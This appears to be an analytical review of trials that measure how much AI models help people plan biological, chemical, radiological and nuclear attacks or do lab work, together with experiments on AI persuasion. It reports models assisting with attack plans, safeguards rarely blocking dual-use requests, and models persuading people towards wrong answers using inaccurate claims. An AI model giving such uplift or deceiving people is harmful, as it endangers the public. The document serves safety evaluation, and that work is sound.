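The total of 57 participants overstates how broad the evidence is, because the written results come from only ten of them. These ten, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences, each did all six sets of written questions. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and typically did one coding task each. Ten other novices might have been noticeably better or worse at using the models.

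Novices with models also outscored experts, who had the internet but no AI, on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The experts averaged 22.2% on the virology test, about five points below the novices with models, and 31.0% on the pathogen test, about ten points below. On a molecular biology test, the experts scored higher, with 32.5% against 25.3%. However, experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices could spend up to an hour and a half. The comparison shows that novices with a model and plenty of time can match experts who have much less time. Nobody measured what the experts would have scored with the same time or the same models.

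On most of the tests, the best model alone did better than the novices who used models. In molecular biology, for example, the models scored 49.2% by themselves and the novices with models scored 25.3%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the novices didn't rely on the models enough, or didn't know how to use them well. If so, the uplift will grow as people get more practice, even if the models stay the same.

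That may not carry over to a real project, where nobody supplies a well-written question with a list of possible answers. People did seem to add something on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But this part of the trial had only 18 questions, with one participant on each, and the organisers ended it early because a few participants had found exam questions posted in full online.

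Participants were also overconfident. On answers they said they were 100% confident in, those with models got about 45% of the marks and those without got about 35%. Someone trying to make a weapon might waste months on a mistake they were this sure about.

The models had their usual safeguards on. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants with models reported little difficulty in obtaining dual-use information. That figure is actually the share of cases in which participants' notes and comments gave no sign of such difficulty, and some people may have had trouble without writing it down. Many of the questions were also about ordinary laboratory work, so there was little reason for a model to refuse them. The finding suggests that the safeguards of 2025 rarely stopped people from getting help with this kind of knowledge, but it is not evidence that they would have failed against an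 open request for help with a weapon.

### Anthropic's trials in 2026

Writing a plan requires people to fit together pieces of knowledge that a set of questions tests separately. In a trial of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave PhD-level biologists without weapons expertise 16 hours of working time to write a complete protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. The scoring rubric had 96 points and listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

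Six biologists had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had a version of Mythos Preview without trained refusals. The Mythos Preview group's protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group, and were significantly better than those of the internet-only group. Mythos Preview also wrote five protocols by itself, as an agent with additional tools. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, so the biologists seem to have added little to what the model could do alone.

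The average improved, but the pass rate stayed at zero because nobody wrote a protocol that would have worked. The best protocol had two critical failures, as did the best one written with Opus 4.6.

Anthropic had decided to call the result notable if the group with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, a tenth of the total. An average is an odd measure for this purpose because it can hide one person's success. If eleven people had made five critical failures each and the twelfth had made none, the average would be about 4.6, well above the threshold, even though one person had a protocol with no critical failures. Counting mistakes in a first draft also leaves out the chance to correct them. Someone at work on a real project could discover a mistake when a step failed and ask the model what went wrong.

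The comparison between models is also uncertain. In an earlier trial with the same measure, ten people with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, about one fewer than the group with its successor, Opus 4.6. The earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three. Different conditions or different people could explain that gap, and the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was only about twice as large.

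In a second trial of Mythos Preview, ten PhD-level biologists each had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophe from start to finish using the model. Several outside experts graded every plan. This time a single plan would have been enough for a notable result, if the graders judged that the model had helped substantially and that someone could credibly carry the plan out, but none qualified. Even the best plans had technical gaps, and the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without flagging the problem. Anthropic describes no control group for this trial, so the graders had to judge how much the model helped by imagining what the same person would have written without it.

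The trials of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 more closely resembled how a group might work. Anthropic formed five teams of three, each with a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift in most parts of the work, but every plan had critical gaps. Self-reported uplift is weak evidence because people can easily mistake easier work for a better plan.

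A parallel trial did include a control group. Seven PhD chemists worked with the model and three used only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the control group. Graders found the plans plausible on paper but limited by practical obstacles that the model could not solve. With only three people in the control group, each person's result makes up a third of its average.

Anthropic also ran an exercise with a harmless goal, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists each worked with an expert in language models for 16 hours. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. The exercise tested whether Mythos 5 makes specialist knowledge less important. It did not measure uplift directly, because every team had the model, but the two questions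 are closely related, since a shortage of specialists is one of the things that hold back would-be weapon-makers. The graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but no team tried to do it that way.

The result was weaker when the exercise was repeated for Mythos 5.1, whose system card Anthropic published in September. Two specialist teams scored slightly higher than three generalist teams, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists noticed some technical problems that the model had not mentioned. Anthropic concludes that generalists with the model largely make up for their lack of expertise but specialists keep a modest advantage. Both rounds are compatible with that conclusion, and a change in the top places means little with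 only five or six teams.

For weapons planning, the Mythos 5.1 card gives ratings by experts who worked with the model. The scale ran from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. Biologists gave a median of 2, meaning information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The scale includes a baseline of textbooks and web search, but as in the earlier scenario trial, the raters judged the model's advantage over the baseline and did not measure it. The chemists' ratings differed by three points, so the results depend heavily on who is on the panel.

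### The Amazon trial

The largest of these trials tested an Amazon model before its release and covered all four kinds of weapon. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, and 527 non-specialists took part, writing attack plans for fictional scenarios. Sixty-seven specialists judged the plans. Some were scientists, and others had experience of terrorism or organised crime from research, policing, intelligence or the military.

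The trial had three groups of about 45 people for each kind of weapon. One group planned for a day with the internet only. Another planned for a day with the model. The third planned without the model on the first day, then used it to improve the same plan on a second day. The team could therefore measure help with writing a new plan separately from help with revising an existing one.

At least two scientists and two security specialists scored each plan without knowing whether its author had access to the model. They rated the accuracy and completeness of each step and estimated its chance of success. If two scores were too far apart, another specialist scored the plan. The graders had instructions not to mark a plan down for brief notes, since a real attacker would have had more time to write.

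The team decided in advance what would count as "material uplift." The model had to improve both new and revised plans on at least one measure. Each improvement had to be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and at least 10% of the measure's range, for example ten points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Kind of weapon | Share of model-assisted work with expert-level instructions | Material uplift | Estimated chance of delivery | Threshold from past plots |
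|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | 19% | No | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | 26% | No | 8% | 17% |

Only the radiological plans met the criterion. The chemical results show most clearly why a comparison is necessary. Graders rated 69% of the chemical work done with the model as expert level, but the model did not provide material uplift. It gave good instructions, but people without it wrote plans that were nearly as good, or failed because of problems that good instructions didn't fix. An evaluator who looked only at the quality of the model's output would have rated the chemical and radiological risks about the same.

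A model can have an effect even when the finding is "no material uplift". In the chemical scenario, it helped people improve the operational side of existing plans, but this did not count as material uplift because new plans showed no matching gain. Requiring both gains reduces false alarms, but it can exclude help that might be enough for an attacker. In at least one of the four areas, new and revised plans changed significantly in opposite directions, so averaging them would have hidden both effects.

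Another weakness of the figures for revised plans is that the people who revised with the model had four more hours to work on their plans, and no group spent those hours revising without it. Some of the improvement must have come from the extra time. The comparison of new plans does not have this problem, and it showed the radiological uplift in the technical measures most clearly.

The last two columns of the table report a separate test of reliability. The graders estimated the chance that each model-assisted plan would succeed in delivering the weapon, or in the nuclear case the stolen material. The team compared the average estimate with how often known plots of that kind had got that far. (The table shows the lower of the scientists' average and the security specialists' average.) Radiological plans easily exceeded their threshold, partly because it was low, since only 3 of 42 recorded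 radiological plots had led to the use of a weapon. The other three kinds of plan would also have reached a threshold of 7%. This test also has no control group, so it indicates how good the plans looked, not how much the model had improved them.

Nobody can check the graders' estimates, because nobody will carry out the plans. The estimates seem too high. Scientists gave the chemical plans an 11% chance of causing mass casualties, whereas about 3% of recorded chemical plots injured or killed 100 people or more. The comparison between the two groups still holds if the graders overestimated both equally, but the absolute figures are much less reliable.

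### Small groups, unpublished rubrics and developers as testers

Most of the trials had a dozen people or fewer in each group. That can be enough to detect a large difference in average scores, as in the virology trial, but it is rarely enough to detect a difference in pass rates. Suppose that in a trial the size of the virology one, with six people in the control group and twelve in the model group, four people with the model wrote a working protocol and nobody without it did. A rise from none to a third would be alarming, but it could be due to chance. If the model made no difference and four of the eighteen people were going to succeed anyway, random assignment would put all four in the model group about one time in six.

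Bigger trials cost more and take longer, and models change in the meantime. Zhang and colleagues published results in February 2026 for models from the first half of 2025. Their finding of a large uplift is unlikely to be out of date, since later models score higher on the same virology test. A finding of little or no uplift goes out of date more easily, because it applies only to the tested model and weaker ones.

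In many trials, outsiders also can't inspect the most important part, the detailed rubric. Developers have a good reason to keep it secret, since a list of everything a working plan needs would be useful to an attacker. But a reader who is told that a protocol had four critical failures can't tell whether a competent biologist would have fixed them in an hour or been stuck for a year. Gupta and colleagues published the measures, the decision rule and part of the instructions to graders, but not the plans, so others can criticise the rule but can't repeat the grading. Even this much openness is unusual. The STREAM researchers found that no developer's model report met all the criteria in their reporting standard.

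Anthropic and Amazon both tested their own products. A developer that does this chooses the participants, the task, the time limit and what counts as a worrying result, and each choice can change the outcome. It also has a commercial interest in a low figure, because a high one may delay a release or require costly safeguards. However, both companies used outside experts and reported some results that were not reassuring. After the radiological finding, Amazon trained its model further, changed its filters and ran the test again itself, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. An outside group with access to the plans and rubric could make that result more convincing by grading a sample of the plans independently, without publishing anything dangerous.

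## Trials in a real laboratory

Laboratory trials, often called wet-lab trials, test whether people who have never done laboratory work can do it with a model's help, using harmless materials in place of dangerous ones. Graders can check the result directly, for example by seeing whether the cells are alive at the end of the week, whereas with a written plan they have to estimate whether it would work. These trials are slow and expensive, and until 2026 the public ones had involved ten people or fewer, or had lasted only a short time.

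### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to a group with access to the internet only and 77 to a group that also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

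Nobody in the trial had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. But most participants were undergraduates, and half of them studied a biological subject, so they had some familiarity with science.

The trial's three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and getting cells to produce a harmless virus. The trial also included a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and a later task in measuring RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to work out a method, pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked.

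The organisers blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, including the AI answers in search engines. They also blocked email and messaging for everyone and let people read forums but not post on them. The models ran without their safety filters. Staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
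|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The risk ratio is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them. Hong and colleagues registered the last row in advance as their main result. Five people in the internet-only group and four in the group with models completed all three core tasks.

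That result seems at odds with the models' scores on written tests. One model in the trial, o3, had outscored most virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, and Zhang and colleagues found large gains when novices used similar models to answer questions. But written tests and laboratory trials measure different things. Batalis (2026) points out in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that a model's ability to find errors planted in a published protocol is not direct evidence that it can help someone whose experiment has failed.

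### Why nine successes leave the question open

Two more successes in the group with models would have reversed the order of the two groups. The confidence interval is correspondingly wide, and is compatible with models cutting novices' chances by three quarters or making them 2.6 times as high. Since the internet-only group had five successes, the group with models would have needed 13 for a statistically significant advantage.

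A trial's power is its chance of finding a significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. The organisers planned for 90% power. They expected 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the group with models to finish the core tasks, a gap wide enough to detect with about 75 people per group. The tasks were much harder than expected, and a trial of the same size is far less informative when few people finish.

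Suppose the true success rate is 7% without models and 21% with them, a gap of 14 percentage points. With 77 people in each group, the observed gap will typically differ from the true one by about 5.5 points by chance (the standard error). The trial tests for an advantage with models at the 5% level, so the observed gap must exceed about 9 points to be significant. The true gap is about 5 points above that threshold, or nearly one standard error, so a trial of this size would detect it about 80% of the time. If models only doubled the rate to 14%, the true gap of 7 points would be below the threshold, and the trial would miss it more often than not.

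| True success rate with models, if 7% succeed without | Chance of detecting it with 77 people per group | People per group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (about 1.4 times as high) | 16% | about 1,070 |
| 14% (twice as high) | 41% | about 240 |
| 21% (three times as high) | 81% | about 75 |

These figures are approximate, but Hong and colleagues' own calculation is similar. They put the power at 36% if models doubled the odds of success and 73% if models tripled them. Tripling the odds here would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%.

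The trial is therefore decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not triple a novice's chance of finishing the core tasks, but it provides little evidence on whether they raised that chance by half or had no effect.

The successes were also concentrated in a few people. If skill at cloning and skill at virus production were unrelated, only about 2% of the internet-only group would have managed both, but 6.6% did. Participants' scores on a nonverbal reasoning test predicted success at cell culture, while how much they used the models did not. Differences between people seem to have mattered at least as much as access to a model, which makes the model's effect harder to detect.

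### Faster progress, but few finished

Individual tasks had more successes to compare, especially cell culture. Among everyone Hong and colleagues assigned to a group, 53 of the 77 people with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 42 of the 76 without (risk ratio 1.25, p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 51 of the 64 with models succeeded, compared with 40 of the 64 without (risk ratio 1.28, p = 0.025).

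Only the second result is significant by the usual standard, yet the two estimates are almost the same. The groups lost similar numbers of people who gave up, 13 and 12, and two of those people in each group had succeeded anyway, so there is little sign that the groups lost different kinds of people, which could have biased the result. A stronger reason for caution is that Hong and colleagues tested four individual tasks in this way without correcting for the number of comparisons, on the grounds that each task measures a different skill. With a Bonferroni correction, neither cell culture result would have been significant. They also tested only for an advantage with models. A test for a difference in either direction would have given a p-value of about 0.05 for the more favourable result.

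The group with models also did better on other measurements of cell culture. It succeeded about six days sooner on average, and its typical successful participant needed three attempts instead of four. The models probably helped modestly with this task.

Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model that uses the results of each task to inform the estimates for the others, and that accounts for differences in participants' ability. For a typical task of this kind, the model estimates that access to AI makes success 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. It gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

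This estimate is more precise than the main result because it uses many more successes, but it depends on the tasks being similar enough for results on one to be evidence about the others. A tendency seen mostly in cell culture may not extend to cloning, where models gave worse advice. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the preregistered result. It's still the best single summary of the trial, and it makes a very large average effect unlikely.

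People with models also got further before they stopped. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models completed each step except the last one in molecular cloning. They estimate an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people progress. The lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who completes the fourth step of a task has also completed the first three. If models only led more people to start a task, that group could stay ahead at many later steps.

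Partial progress could matter in a real project, which can continue past eight weeks. Someone who has reached the final step may finish with another month of practice. But they could also stay stuck there indefinitely, and a trial that ends on a fixed date can't show which would have happened.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had models came to think the models helped less, while those without them increasingly thought models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Four in ten participants with models never uploaded a picture to one, although a photo of a dish of unhealthy cells is an obvious thing to ask about.

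### Wrong advice before the bench work began

The poor results in molecular cloning at first looked like a failure of hands-on skill. According to the original records, 60 of the 77 people with AI models requested materials for the task, and 56 of those requested the correct ones. Only 12 produced the correct DNA, so most people seemed to have a sound design but failed to carry it out.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio and RAND, published a different account in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many people recorded as having requested the correct pieces of DNA had also requested incorrect ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and four used the right pieces with the wrong method, which left 29 whose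 design could have worked.

| People counted | Number | The 12 successes as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to the group with models | 77 | 16% |
| Those who requested materials | 60 | 20% |
| Those who used a right combination and a right method | 29 | 41% |

The 16% figure is the one to compare with the internet-only group's, because random assignment made the two groups similar. The 41% is the success rate at the bench among people who had a workable design. Those people may also have been more careful, more persistent or better at getting help from a model, and so more likely to succeed at the bench too. Nobody knows how the others would have done with a correct design, so Rodriguez and colleagues say that the rate at the hands-on stage "could be as high as 41%".

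Counting only the last attempt may raise the figure further, because the group of 29 then excludes anyone who tried the right pieces, failed at the bench and switched to wrong ones. Even so, 17 of the 29 failed with a workable design, so bench skill, or something else after the design stage, remained a serious obstacle.

The models often gave wrong advice about which pieces to choose, even though a person can do that work entirely at a computer, where a language model ought to be most useful. Hong and colleagues had noticed part of this problem. People with models requested their first materials sooner than the internet-only group but were no more likely to get the request right.

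Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better than the mid-2025 models did. They suggest that future trials could therefore find more uplift. This seems plausible, particularly because novices write many bad prompts, but better advice does not necessarily lead to better results in the laboratory.

If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable design, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the cloning task. That is 32%, compared with 18% of the internet-only group, so models would have made success about 1.8 times as likely on one of the three core tasks. The true gain from fixing this one problem would probably be smaller, since 41% is probably too high for a less selected group. This rough calculation also ignores any help newer models may give with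 other steps.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, with ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab. The task, which took about three days, was to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein. Five people had only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model.

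On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. This could easily be luck. If four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, random assignment would put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group about one time in four. After a second attempt, four people in the ChatGPT group had finished. For the other group, the paper states a total of three, but its account of the second attempts implies two.

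Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, for example by suggesting how to write another prompt. This let the team observe every stage of the work, but it probably helped the internet-only group finish and so narrowed the difference between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that the task was too easy to separate the groups well, and they recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. The Active Site trial shows that a task can also be too hard, because the comparison is just as uninformative when almost nobody finishes with AI either.

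The observations may be more useful than the scores. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could see and hear kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, argues that confident mistakes like this can waste hours in a laboratory and tempt people to improvise unsafely. The text-based o1 model the team used in the trial largely avoided the problem, but volunteers complained that its answers were too long and slowed them down.

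Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that researchers should put less effort into statistical significance and more into recording where people get stuck and why. The reanalysis of the Active Site trial supports keeping such records, since the notebooks explained a failure that didn't show in the success rates. But it doesn't support giving up on large groups, because without a control group of reasonable size, an observer who watched people struggle with a model's bad advice couldn't tell whether they would have done better without it.

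### The dispute over tacit knowledge

If dangerous laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing, a chatbot that provides only words may not add much to the risk. Romero-Severson and colleagues consider lack of skill one of the main barriers to novices making biological weapons. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach skills such as sterile technique better than text, which would explain the popularity of YouTube.

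In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a long procedure reliably and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, so a lack of laboratory experience is weak protection.

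They also sort tacit knowledge by why it is hard to pass on. Some is judgement that experts could write down but usually don't. Some is muscle memory, and some is spread across a team whose members each know part of the work. A language model could plausibly supply the unwritten judgement, especially if it was trained on thousands of discussions of failed experiments, but it can't practise the physical skills for the user.

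Jia and colleagues note that US institutions award about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine a year, and that 7,500 students compete annually in iGEM, an international contest in engineering organisms. These numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but they are weaker evidence that someone could do it alone, because students have teachers, equipped laboratories and tested procedures.

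The Active Site trial comes closer to that situation, since nobody taught the participants the techniques. More than half of the internet-only group learned cell culture in eight weeks. The organisers had expected this task to be hard because it depends on tacit skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. The group's success is good evidence for Jia and colleagues' view of basic skills.

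The results for the harder tasks are less clear. Fewer than one in five people in either group succeeded at cloning or at virus production. Much of the failure in cloning happened at the design stage, so not all of it is evidence of a tacit barrier. People could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, which left them less time for it. A better test of the tacit barrier would give everyone a correct design and a written procedure. If most people still failed, the obstacle would be in the hands-on work.

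Even then, the dispute over what an attacker needs would continue. Jia and colleagues' conclusion depends on the claim that the simplest route to harm requires no expert judgement. Harmless tasks can measure how quickly people learn a given skill, but not whether that skill is enough to make a weapon. The Active Site trial also supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

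### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast for completing the core tasks was 12% without models and 27% with them. The actual rates were 6.6% without models and 5.2% with them.

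Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. Virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated novices the most, with medians of 30% and 40%, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it was to learn. But they also expected the smallest proportional gain from the models, a factor of about 1.33, which is close to the pooled estimate of 1.42. Both patterns are uncertain because there were only 17 virologists.

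The results changed the forecasters' opinions only slightly. When 65 of them answered again three months later, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 had fallen from 0.3% to 0.2%, and nearly half had not changed their answer. That seems a reasonable response to a surprising result with a wide confidence interval.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what a repeat of the trial with newer models would find. After seeing the 2025 results, the median forecaster expected 7% of the group with models to finish the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The forecasters made these predictions before the reanalysis showed how much of the cloning failure was due to bad advice. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as yet to be done.

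### Novices or experts

Some people who work on biosecurity think novices are the wrong people to test. Trained biologists can ask better questions and reject bad answers, so they will probably benefit from an improved model before novices do. A developer that waited for novices to succeed in a laboratory might learn that its model is dangerous long after people with some training could misuse it.

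Two past cases give this objection some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate training in science. The FBI attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a senior researcher at a US Army laboratory. On this view, the most worrying person is someone who already has many of the skills but lacks a particular piece of knowledge that a model could supply.

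Novices are worth studying because there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million wanted to kill on a massive scale. There would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans, while the expected number among 200,000 people with biology doctorates would be 0.2. This illustration assumes that intent is equally common in both groups and leaves out how much likelier an expert is to succeed. If an expert were 1,500 times as likely to succeed, the two groups would pose the same risk. But marginal risk depends on how much a model changes those chances, so an expert who could already do the work without a model adds to the total risk but not to the marginal risk.

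The existing trials can't settle whether models help experienced biologists more or less than beginners. Hong and colleagues found no sign that how much models helped people depended on their biology experience, but everyone in their trial was close to a beginner. The evidence on working scientists mostly concerns legitimate research. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

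Trials with experts are also harder to design. Two biologists can differ far more in ability than two beginners, so a small trial could put the stronger ones in one group by chance. One remedy, which Zhang and colleagues used in part of their trial, is to have each person work both with and without a model.

METR published lessons from the trial by one of its senior authors, who calls for pilots of trials with experts to start now. Experts are scarce, trials with them need closer oversight, and success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure. The same author doesn't know whether trials like Active Site's overstate or understate AI's real-world effect. Participants may be slow to learn how to use a model well, and outside developers may take months to build tools that make it more useful.

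### How often to repeat the work

Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The Active Site trial lasted eight weeks, after long preparation by a team of four, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from individual releases, to check how to interpret results from the quicker written tests. Finding skilled staff for these trials is harder than finding funding. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of building a major biology benchmark. Most of that is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap once the participants are in place.

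The proposal assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial later finds a problem. The risk would have been higher for a few months, which may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. A developer that has released a model's weights can't tighten its safeguards afterward, so for open-weight models the trial would have to come before the release.

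## Experiments on persuasion, phishing and hacking

Persuasion, phishing and hacking are easier to test than weapon-making because people already do them for a living. Researchers can hire canvassers or recruit hackers and compare a model's work with theirs. The tests can also come much closer to the harmful act, since volunteers can really change their minds, click a link in a fake email or break into a network built for the test.

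Most of the persuasion and phishing studies test whether the model can do the task as well as a person, whereas most of the hacking studies, like the biology trials, give people the model to use as a tool.

### Models against human persuaders

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) studied 900 people in ten-minute online debates on topics such as school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against another participant or GPT-4, and rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate. Some opponents received personal details about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation.

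When GPT-4 had these details, participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in debates between two people who didn't have them (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). The paper's headline figure, that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, is the same result converted from odds to a share (1.81/2.81), and it excludes cases where the two were equally persuasive. On the five-point scale, the average gain was about a third of a point.

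Without personal details, GPT-4's advantage was 22%, which could easily be chance. *Author Correction* (2026), by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, fixes a calculation error behind the original paper's claim that GPT-4 did significantly better with the details than without them. The correct p-value for that difference is 0.07. The finding that GPT-4 with personal details beat people still stands, but the study can't show how much the details contributed.

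The human debaters in that study had no financial reason to try hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid their human persuaders for succeeding. Some of the 1,242 participants took a ten-question quiz, with a reward for correct answers, while a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them to choose a given answer, sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

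Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. But they would have chosen some of those answers anyway, so accuracy is a better measure of the harm. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. That fell to 62.4% when a human argued for wrong answers and to 55.1% when Claude did, a drop about twice as large.

Claude's lead over human persuaders started at about 13 percentage points and fell by about one point per question, mainly because people became less willing to follow Claude when it argued for wrong answers. They did not become less willing to follow humans who did the same. A model that lies to the same person repeatedly may therefore lose its advantage, at least when that person can tell it was wrong.

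In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive than people overall, but it was better at arguing for wrong answers. This comparison is weaker because the human results came from the earlier experiment. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) cites some studies in which models were at least as persuasive as people and others in which they were less persuasive, and attributes much of the variation to context.

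### What makes models persuasive

The largest experiments tested political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100. In the average condition, the conversation moved them 9.4 points towards the model's position, relative to a control group. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them 15.9 points.

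Information had the clearest effect. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be persuasive. Personal details about the participant added only 0.4 points. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, lists large studies that found little benefit from personalization and smaller ones that found some.

Extra training made a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. At each turn, the system generated at least a dozen possible replies and used the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. Someone with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive chatbot that no provider monitors.

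About 30% of the claims made by the most persuasive combinations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But the inaccuracy doesn't seem to have made them more persuasive, because a model told to make up facts was no more persuasive than one told to use real ones.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with much stronger human opponents. Fifty-six elite debaters took part, including four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Many later returned for a second round after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

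| Persuader | Average shift compared with control, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI at human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without those limits | about 13 |

The AI's advantage came from writing more, faster. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers slowed the models down and shortened their messages, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

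The last experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a control conversation, Claude raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. The donations were real, but giving away part of a small bonus is much easier than giving away savings.

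### What a survey shift means for an election

A 13-point shift is a change in the average score, not the percentage of people who changed sides. If ten people each move from 60 to 73, the average rises by 13 points and nobody changes sides. Among participants who first opposed the position, however, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with members of the various human groups. Each position concerned a single policy, and a voter may change their mind about one policy without changing which party they vote for.

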